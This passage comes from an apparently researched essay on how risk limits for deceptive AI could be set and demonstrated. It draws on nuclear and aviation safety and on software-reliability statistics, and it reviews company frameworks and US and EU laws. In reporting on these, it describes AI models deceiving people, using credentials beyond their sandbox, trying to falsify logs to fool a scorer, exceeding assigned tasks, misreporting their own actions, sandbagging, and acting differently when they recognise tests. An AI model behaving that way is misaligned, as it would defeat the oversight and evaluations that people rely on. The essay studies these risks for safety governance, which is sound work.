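The larger problem is estimating the probability to compare with the limit. Nuclear engineers have seen few damaged cores, but they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and they know how those failures could combine to cause an accident. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI has little such historical data, and that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic. A developer therefore can't list the parts of a model whose failure would lead to deception, or look up how often each one fails.

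A deceptive AI system, unlike a valve, may also behave better when an inspector is watching. The nearest equivalent in a nuclear plant is a saboteur, and some nuclear limits leave out sabotage. Gordon and colleagues record that France's limit on core damage in new plants excludes malicious acts. In 1980 the NRC's advisers cited sabotage as one reason it would be hard to show with great confidence that large-scale melting of fuel was much rarer than one in 10,000 reactor-years. Even industries with good failure records therefore offer little help in quantifying the danger from deceptive AI.

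The rule against catastrophic single failures applies well to AI because it doesn't require a probability. A developer can assume that its model will deceive, however unlikely that seems, and ask whether a catastrophe would follow. If only the model's honesty would prevent one, the arrangement fails the test, no matter how well the model did in evaluations. The FAA also tells manufacturers to check whether one cause could disable several safeguards at once, and by that standard a second copy of the same model is a doubtful backup.

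Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They think today's opaque models cannot support such guarantees, and they call for research into provably safe AI systems. They seem right about the models themselves, but a company can still guarantee some things about a model's surroundings, such as that it is not connected to machinery it could misuse.

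ALARP can also be applied to AI. A company that believes its agent is already safe enough would still have to add a cheap safeguard that made it safer. When nobody can calculate a risk, regulators can require specific precautions, as the FAA does for escape slides. Before 1975, American engineers had no method for quantifying a reactor's overall safety, so nuclear regulators worked largely this way, making pessimistic assumptions about accidents and requiring several layers of protection.

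In 1974 biologists went further and paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they could not rule out creating a dangerous germ. A conference the following year let most of the work resume under strict guidelines, which AI Impacts says were gradually relaxed as the experiments proved mostly safe. Paul Berg, who had led the committee that asked for the pause, later said the scientists had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be cautious when they had no data.

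### Chosen and imposed risks

People tolerate more danger when they choose it. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the deaths and benefits from activities such as skiing and electricity generation. He estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. The gap in HSE's limits is much smaller. Workers, who are paid and can in principle leave, may face ten times the risk that an employer may impose on the public.

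Starr inferred which risks people find acceptable from the risks they already tolerate. This inference works only if people know the risks and have alternatives. For example, a family's living beside a chemical plant because the rent is low does not clearly show that they accept the plant's risks.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that no level of risk is acceptable in itself, because people choose between options that each have costs and benefits as well as risks. Suppose the software company calculates that its agent has a 0.005% chance a year of causing a disaster, half its break-even limit. If restricting the agent's access would cut the chance to 0.0005% at almost no cost, the original risk is no longer acceptable, even though it is below the limit. The break-even rule leaves out this option when it only compares using the agent with not using it.

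The company has at least chosen to use an agent. Its customers may not know that the agent exists, and the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to anything. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery has the same weakness, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, while a developer who launched a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had not consented.

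Still, requiring every exposed person to agree would be too strict. If each neighbour of a proposed power station had a veto, few stations would be built, and a single objector could deny a medical AI system to every patient it might cure. Societies usually rely on public institutions to accept such risks on people's behalf.

HSE's limits came out of that kind of process. After an inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE quotes him as writing that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The limit for accidents that kill 50 people comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the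 sites had made improvements.

Public concern can also justify action against a risk that is already very low. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million in Britain each year, below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because the landlords were saving money by endangering their tenants.

Compton's limit had no such backing. The Manhattan Project was secret, so the people whose lives were at risk could not object. Kent recommended that people agree on acceptable risk limits well before future experiments, and that experts with no stake in the work join the debate.

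### Who should set a limit for AI

Governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and companies have to show that they meet the standard. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan contrast this with AI, where they found that developers mostly governed themselves. They also note that safety rules often arrive only after a disaster. For example, the United States passed its first safety law for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed. Rules that follow a catastrophe would come too late if nobody could recover from it.

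Under a new American route for licensing reactors, applicants propose their own measures of risk and the levels they will meet, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still decides whether to grant the licence, which matters because an applicant has an obvious interest in choosing a measure that makes its design look safer than it is.

AI experts see the same conflict of interest. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 166 experts that the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and others ran in autumn 2024. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set limits alone (−1.43), leaned against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people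 affected (1.08).

The participants were less sure how to justify a limit on the probability of harm. They mildly supported using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), but not Starr's approach of inferring limits from the risks people accept in daily life (−0.02). They also tended to agree that limits from other industries may not suit AI (0.82), so they seem to have regarded those limits as a starting point at best. When they were asked whether a company should be strictly forbidden to deploy a system that exceeds a risk limit, their average response was exactly zero, which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to the poor state of risk estimation.

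The survey has some weaknesses. The organisers invited people from the OECD's own network and selected AI researchers, and 31% of those who gave a country lived in the United States. The questions assumed that limits are useful, which may have made limits look more popular than they are. The questions were also about how to set a limit, so the answers don't show what chance of catastrophe the experts would accept.

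Participants gave more weight to input from academics (1.43) than from the general public (0.66), and some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That concern is a good reason to let specialists estimate a risk, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether it is worth taking, because expertise in AI doesn't give anyone special authority to decide what other people should risk their lives for.

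## Dividing a risk limit and showing that a system meets it

Suppose a regulator tells the software company that its agent's chance of causing a disaster must be below one in 10,000. The company can't tell whether the agent complies until it knows what counts as a disaster, which versions of the agent the limit covers, and what period it applies to. The company then needs evidence that the agent meets the limit, which is very hard to get for a limit this low, even when the agent has no reason to deceive anyone.

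### Harm, system and period

Risk assessors usually state risks per year so that they can compare them. A one in 10,000 chance over three months is about one in 2,500 over a year and one in 250 over ten years, if the risk stays constant. NASA accepts up to a one in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor. An astronaut who flew three missions at that limit would face a risk of about one in 90.

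Failures per unit of time aren't always the right measure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend a failure rate for software that continuously controls something dangerous, and the probability of failure when needed for a safety system that acts only in an emergency. An agent that edits code all day resembles the continuous controller, while a monitor that should stop it resembles the emergency system. They also show that a rate of one failure per billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Similarly, if 10,000 companies each used an agent with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster every three months, they could expect about four disasters a year in total.

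A limit also has to specify which causes of harm it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that the total allowed risk barely changed, although the new number looks more than three times as lenient.

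Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, the limit would usually apply to the increase in risk. Measuring that increase requires a baseline, and it is unclear whether the baseline should include rival companies' AI systems. If it does, each developer might excuse a dangerous release by saying that its competitors' models are already dangerous.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

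A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm, while a capability threshold is a level of ability at which further safeguards or a halt are needed. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they concern the harm itself, but harder to apply because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

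For example, a company might limit the chance that its agent sabotages a product to one in 10,000 a year. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent will try once during the year, the attempt must have less than a 1% chance of succeeding. The company could therefore require more safeguards for any model that, when told to attempt sabotage, gets it past the reviewers more than once in 100 attempts. About 300 attempts that all failed would be reasonable evidence that a model was below this threshold, provided it was really trying. But if the chance that the agent will try is 10%, the 1% threshold is ten times too lenient, and testing the model's ability to sabotage would not reveal the mistake.

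This is one reason to accept Koessler and colleagues' further advice that a risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding it might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a company could underestimate the risk to stay under the threshold. Setting the threshold in advance at least makes it harder to estimate the risk first and then declare it acceptable.

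According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies still relied on capability thresholds in 2026, and their safety frameworks often did not explain how to add separate risks together. This matters because a company that accepts a one in 10,000 risk from each of ten separate dangers accepts a total risk of about one in 1,000.

### RobotCorp's one in 10,000

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed attempt to divide a limit, using an invented company called RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories, and it wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of their software. The researchers drafted a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough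 for a stated use.

The safety case aims to show that the agent, including any updates, has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm through the code it writes over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss of over $10 million. Harm counts if it occurs at any point in the lifetime of a product built with that code. A robot could kill someone years later, so a quarter without accidents would not show that the agent had met the limit.

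| Source of harm | Largest chance allowed | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 | No derivation of the figure |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed |

The three smaller allowances add up to one in 10,000 only if every possible accident belongs to exactly one category. An accident with several causes goes under the dominant one, but Barrett and colleagues have not yet tested this rule on mixed cases, such as an outsider persuading the agent to help with an attack that an employee then fails to stop.

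The scheming allowance is also not fully divided. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through the agent's direct actions on RobotCorp's own systems. The researchers say they have not set the allocations, yet their draft gives the code alone a limit of one in 40,000. If the code's risk were just below that limit, almost none of the allowance would remain for the agent's direct actions.

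They also admit that they give no derivation for the one in 10,000 figure and don't assess how confident anyone should be in it. They rate this as a moderate problem, but it affects every number below that figure. Under the break-even rule, a one in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million is worth taking for any benefit above about $1,000. RobotCorp's limit may therefore be far too strict for a loss of that size and could be far too lax for an accident that killed hundreds of people, yet both count the same under the definition of harm. The people working beside the robots also have a claim to protection that a calculation of RobotCorp's profit would leave out.

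RobotCorp could not rely on the model developer's assurances alone. Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming within Google. Reviewers took severe harm to mean losses above $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's figure. The argument also depended partly on Google's oversight, which customers do not get with the model.

### Why the limit needs a billion tests

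To see what evidence the scheming limit would require, suppose that the agent makes 10,000 code changes in the three months. This number is only for illustration. If each change carries the same independent risk, the limit per change is

(1 ÷ 40,000) ÷ 10,000 = 2.5 in a billion.

The 3/*n* rule used earlier for failure rates is known as the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. By this rule, RobotCorp would need

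3 ÷ 0.0000000025 = 1.2 billion

independent changes without a failure. If the true risk were at or above the limit, a clean run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time. This is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence, and it does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 1.9 billion changes.

At 10,000 changes every three months, 1.2 billion changes would take 30,000 years. Counting whole three-month deployments instead wouldn't help, because RobotCorp would need 120,000 of them without unacceptable harm, which is also 30,000 years' worth.

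The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked for them. If RobotCorp's tests exposed only half of all harmful changes, it would need 2.4 billion clean results. If the tests could never expose a certain kind of sabotage, no number of clean results could rule it out.

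### What software engineers already knew

Engineers encountered this difficulty long before language models. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear, and a single failure would give only a crude estimate of the failure rate.

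Fixing faults during testing does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue until the programs were reliable enough. One program would need 23 bugs removed, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Even the most favourable program would need 45,000 years. The remaining bugs rarely cause trouble, so each takes longer to find than the one before.

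Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after seeing a system run without failure. For an observer who starts out with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, they calculate the chance of a further period *t* without failure, after a clean period *t*₀, as

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is only 50%. If we count RobotCorp's code changes instead of hours, an observer would need to see about 400 million clean changes before the chance of harm in the next 10,000 fell to one in 40,000. That is a third of the number the rule of three gives, but still far beyond ordinary experience.

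An observer who already had good reason to trust the system would need less testing. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons and found them too weak to make up for the shortfall in testing. For example, if a developer's last ten systems all met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will. This assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for AI models because they can behave very differently from one version to the next.

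Trying to fix one fault can also introduce another, and only a long run without failures afterwards can rule that out. RobotCorp's limit covers updates to the agent, so each update could make much of the earlier testing irrelevant.

Both papers show that no feasible amount of testing could establish that software is extremely reliable, though it could still be so. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour did not cover software faults. The industry's software guidance relied on good development practice instead of a numerical target for these faults, because the available estimation methods were not trustworthy enough.

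Much faster computers have weakened part of the argument. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that extreme reliability might be measurable if a system receives inputs slowly in use but engineers can test it quickly. A coding agent may be such a system, since an agent that makes 10,000 changes in three months makes only one every 13 minutes. If each computer could generate and check a change in a minute, 10,000 computers could run 1.2 billion tests in about 83 days.

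But somebody has to decide whether each change is harmful. At ten minutes per change, human reviewers would need about 100,000 working years. A program could do it faster, but the result would depend on whether it recognised subtle sabotage. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make the same point about software in general. When computing is cheap, the number of tests matters less, and doubts about the simulated environment and the method of judging results matter more. They also say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available about it, contrary to the common belief that they had set a fixed number.

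### Systems that wait and copies that fail together

These calculations assume that the chance of failure stays the same from one trial to the next. Butler and Finelli warn that a system whose failure rate changes over time needs even more testing, because testers have to measure the rate at each point. A deceptive agent might behave well for months and change only when it sees a worthwhile opportunity.

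Suppose one change in ten million offers such an opportunity, and the agent always takes it. Over 10,000 changes, the chance of sabotage is about one in 1,000, which is 40 times RobotCorp's limit for scheming. But a million representative tests would have a 90% chance of containing no such opportunity, in which case the agent would pass them all. MIRI compares this kind of hidden failure to a flat spare tyre, which the driver discovers only when another tyre fails.

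Testers can reduce the number of trials by staging opportunities for sabotage. If an opportunity arises in one change in ten million, the agent can take it up to 2.5% of the time without exceeding the limit of 2.5 in a billion per change. By the rule of three, 120 staged opportunities without sabotage would be enough to support that, instead of 1.2 billion trials. But the testers must know which opportunities would lead the agent to commit sabotage and how often they occur, and the agent must not recognise the staged ones as tests.

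Copies of the agent may all behave alike, so testing 10,000 of them on nearly the same task could provide little more evidence than testing one.

Copies can also fail together in use. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, each with a one in 40,000 chance of serious harm over three months. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one company is harmed is about 2.5%, and there is almost no chance that many are. If instead every copy fails in response to the same event, such as a news report that all the agents read, the chance of any harm falls to one in 40,000, but all 1,000 companies are harmed at once. The expected number of companies harmed is the same in both cases. Each company could truthfully report that it had met its limit, but a regulator responsible for the whole economy would have good reason to treat the second case as far more dangerous.

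### Multiplying layers of protection

An engineer might object that nobody needs to show such reliability for the agent alone, because other safeguards could stop its code from causing an accident. Suppose the agent attempts sabotage in one change in 1,000, reviewers miss one attempt in 1,000, and the robot's physical limits fail to contain one missed attempt in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one in a billion, which is below 2.5 in a billion. Testers could support each figure with about 3,000 trials, or 9,000 in total instead of 1.2 billion.

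The multiplication is valid only if one safeguard's failure does not make another's more likely. Butler and Finelli show how much this assumption matters with an example of three versions of a program, each of which runs once a second and fails on one input in a million. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

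Experiments have given good reason to doubt that failures are independent. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000, but different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

One explanation is that some problems are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of harmful changes are hard to recognise, and each of two reviewers misses 10% of those but none of the rest. Each reviewer then misses one harmful change in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same change only once in a million. In fact both miss one in 10,000, because all their mistakes fall within the same 1% of changes.

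A deceptive agent makes this worse by attempting only changes that are difficult to recognise. Both reviewers then miss the same one attempt in 100. The engineer who had measured each reviewer on ordinary attempts and multiplied the results would underestimate how often both miss an attempt by a factor of 10,000.

Ordinary testing also can't easily show that safeguards are independent. Butler and Finelli give an example in which engineers who assume independence expect two versions of a program to fail together once in ten billion hours, when the true rate is once in ten million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so the engineers would go on believing the system was 1,000 times safer than it was.

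Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this problem in RobotCorp's case. Their argument for code review holds only if its parts share no way of failing, and they list the possibility of a shared failure as an unresolved objection of high severity. For instance, if the agent helps write the tools that check its code, those tools may have the same blind spots.

Extra layers are still useful. Littlewood and Strigini accept that different versions of a program improve reliability, though by less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Layers help most when they work differently from the agent and lie outside its control. Suppose engineers could show that a mechanical stop contains all but one in 10,000 dangerous movements, whatever the software does. The agent and its reviewers together would then need to let through fewer than one dangerous change in 40,000, which 120,000 clean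 tests could support. But a mechanical stop protects people only from the movements it was built to prevent, so it would not prevent a $10 million loss from sabotage that halted a customer's production line.

Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

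If the evidence still falls short, Littlewood and Strigini see three options: use the system with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, don't use it, or openly accept a less strict requirement. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. RobotCorp's imaginary managers postponed the choice because most of the evidence for their safety case did not yet exist. Instead of deciding whether to deploy the agent, they considered whether to pay for more safeguards and testing.

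## The limits companies and governments apply to AI deception

RobotCorp's limit of one in 10,000 is a probability of harm, but real developers and governments seldom limit deception that way. Some limits cap a model's score on a test of honesty, while others describe an ability to deceive that would call for stronger safeguards. Some developers judge the risk as a whole and summarize it in a word such as "low". Laws mostly specify how large a harm developers must plan for and which incidents they must report.

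At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define when severe risks from their models would become intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) adds that 27 countries and the EU also announced plans to define such thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a safety framework, a document explaining how a developer will keep severe risks at an acceptable level.

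### xAI's honesty score

xAI, which develops the Grok models, used to have an unusually clear numerical limit on deception. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a model was fit to deploy only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK.

MASK compares two answers from the same model. Testers ask a neutral question to find out what the model takes to be true, then pressure it to say something else. For example, a model might say that a manufacturer recalled a toaster because it caught fire, but deny the recall when told to act as the manufacturer's press officer. The denial is a lie because it contradicts the model's earlier answer. A model that had never heard of the recall might deny it both times, which would be an error. Unlike an ordinary quiz, MASK can therefore distinguish dishonesty from ignorance.

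The limit was so lenient that a model could lie in answer to 499 of 1,000 questions and still pass. xAI's limit for answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry was ten times as strict, at 1 in 20.

MASK also measures the wrong kind of dishonesty for this purpose. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the framework, objects that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. That seems largely right, because a model that lies as a press officer is following instructions, while a scheming model pursues its own goal and might answer every MASK question honestly. A limit of 1 in 200 would have made Grok lie less in roles like the press officer, but it might not have made catastrophic deception much less likely.

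xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, drops the limit and sets no other score that would stop a release. xAI now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment". The company still measures lying. In its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, it defines deception as the rate at which the model knowingly makes false statements meant to pass as true, and tests for it with a modified version of the MASK benchmark. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which the company published under its newer name, SpaceXAI, also has a section on a version of MASK.

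Even a weak numerical limit is useful. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that an explicit limit makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. For example, anyone can compare xAI's two frameworks and see what the company dropped, which would be much harder if both had promised only good judgement.

### Limits on the ability to deceive

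OpenAI's limits concern what a model can do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

- **Tier 1.** The model deceives only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily. It might do slightly worse on a test when told to.
- **Tier 2.** The model handles long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought. For example, it can hide a flaw in software that survives expert review.
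- **Tier 3.** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can neither reliably detect nor rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. None includes a success rate, so if a model's hidden flaws survived expert review one time in five, two testers could reasonably disagree about whether it "reliably" evades detection. The tiers also combine skill at work with skill at hiding, so it is unclear where to put a model that hides its actions very well but is mediocre at everything else.

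A model in Tier 2 might also be able to make itself look like a model in Tier 1. OpenAI has partly addressed this by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had. That is a sensible policy for deception, but it works only if testers remain doubtful when the results look reassuring.

Google DeepMind takes a similar approach in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the version on METR's list. Its provisions on misalignment, also exploratory, set a warning level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness (a grasp of their own circumstances, such as whether they are being tested) that nobody can rule out that they would undermine human control if no further safeguards were added. The first extra safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A second warning level applies once such monitoring is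 no longer enough.

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a limit that would apply to every developer. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it could substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety. They single out this deception because a model that can mislead its testers undermines all the other limits.

The researchers have high confidence in this principle but doubt that current methods can detect such deception reliably. They therefore suggest a measurable substitute, in which they have less confidence. A model would cross the line if it could tell tests from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there was strong evidence that it was aligned. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, but on 100 cases, half of them tests, a model that guessed would still score 60 or more about 3% of the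 time, so testers would need a larger set to be sure.

The figure of 60% is fairly cautious. A model with that accuracy that misbehaved whenever it believed it was in real use would misbehave in about 40% of its tests. If the tests were independent, it would have only a 0.6% chance of passing ten of them in a row. But a model could instead misbehave only when it was almost certain it wasn't being tested, and its average accuracy would then be a poor measure of the danger.

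Raman and colleagues want developers to measure situational awareness often during training and to stop scaling up a model that reaches the limit. They hope to catch the model before it learns to hide what it knows. As they acknowledge, a model that always answered the test questions at random would score 50% however sophisticated it became. They would allow an exception for strong evidence of alignment, but much of that evidence would also come from tests, which are least reliable for a model that recognises them.

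It is unclear which current models would cross the line. AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, but this doesn't settle whether that model would cross it. A model that assumed everything was a test would identify every test correctly, but would score only 50% on an even mix of tests and real use.

The timing of a test also matters, because customers can retrain some models after release. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers several kinds of strategic deception, including lying under pressure, deliberately underperforming in tests, and a broader dishonesty that a model can pick up from flawed training data. The researchers found that contaminating 1–5% of the data was enough to make models dishonest in other areas too. Lowering the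 share of bad examples made models only slightly more honest. A model that met a limit on deception at release might therefore exceed it after a customer trained it further on carelessly chosen data, and neither the developer nor the customer might think to repeat the test.

### Anthropic's "low" risk

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes some of the evidence. Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, it said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says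 makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The "low" rating cannot be calculated from the 3.1% figure. It depends on judgements about how often the model would find a similar weakness in real use, what it would do next, and whether a monitor would stop it. The arguments in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* depend on similar judgements.

The "low" rating would be hard to prove wrong because people understand "low" differently. It might mean one in 100 to one reader and one in a million to another. If a disaster would do 10,000 times as much harm as using the model does good, the break-even probability of disaster is about one in 10,000. The first reader's figure is about 100 times that, and the second's is about a hundredth of it, so both could accept the rating but disagree about whether to use the model.

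The underlying evidence is also open to dispute. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, another LessWrong post, criticises both Anthropic and OpenAI for drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday use. This objection is strong for catastrophic deception, since everyday tasks seldom give a model much to gain by lying. Outside reviewers can help by saying whether they agree with a rating, as METR did when it called its agreement with one of Anthropic's earlier claims "Uncertain", but they too have to argue about what a rating's wording means.

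### The release OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately.

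This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable release because of alignment tests. Customers had reason to want the model, which was supposed to be much better at working without human help. But the case also shows how little outsiders can learn about a limit from a published framework. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe what a model can do, whereas these two evaluations measured what it tended to do, so nobody could have worked out from the tiers which results would stop the release.

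Comparing a model with its predecessor is informative, but it can't show that either is safe enough. GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI had released earlier in September, was itself one of the worse performers in AISI's simulated attack scenarios. A rule that each new model must be at least as honest as the last would prevent honesty from declining, but it would also allow whatever rate of deception the first model had.

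A model that deceived just as often but recognised the two evaluations might have met the bar. A better result from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, would therefore not by itself show that the newer model was more honest.

A limit that applies only at release would come too late for some risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff start using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

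### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. xAI quotes the law's definition of such a risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

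- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Both numbers describe the size of the harm, but the definition doesn't say how probable the harm must be before the risk is "material". One developer could set the threshold at one in 100 and another at one in a million. The definition also counts only harm from a "single incident", so an agent that cost 1,000 companies $2 million each in unrelated incidents would do $2 billion of damage without meeting it. Damage from diffuse sandbagging could fall outside the definition for the same reason.

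SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days of discovering them. These include cases in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. They count only if they happen outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

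The incidents of July 2026 show how much of this wording is open to interpretation. Mythos 5's fake identities would probably fall outside the provision on deception, because the model used them on a software maintainer and not on Anthropic. The agents in OpenAI's exercise came closer to being covered, because they tried to falsify logs to fool a scorer they thought OpenAI was running, and the exercise tested hacking, not deception. But the scorer did not exist, and someone would have to decide whether the attempts materially increased the risk of catastrophe. In practice the developer decides first, because it has the logs.

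A duty to report incidents also covers only deception that a developer discovers, so a company with excellent monitoring might report several cases a year and look worse than one that seldom checks.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three states sets a maximum rate of deception or probability of catastrophe.

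The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. The code covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that deceives its overseers falls mainly under loss of control. Each developer defines its own levels of risk and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

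OpenAI and xAI wrote their 2026 frameworks partly to satisfy the code, and some of the wording is almost identical. Both companies promise to allow a margin of safety when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. But neither gives a numerical limit for deception, so the margin is hard to check.

| Limit | What it measures | Number | Who first decides whether a model meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, until June 2026 | Benchmark score | Lies on fewer than 1 in 2 questions | xAI |
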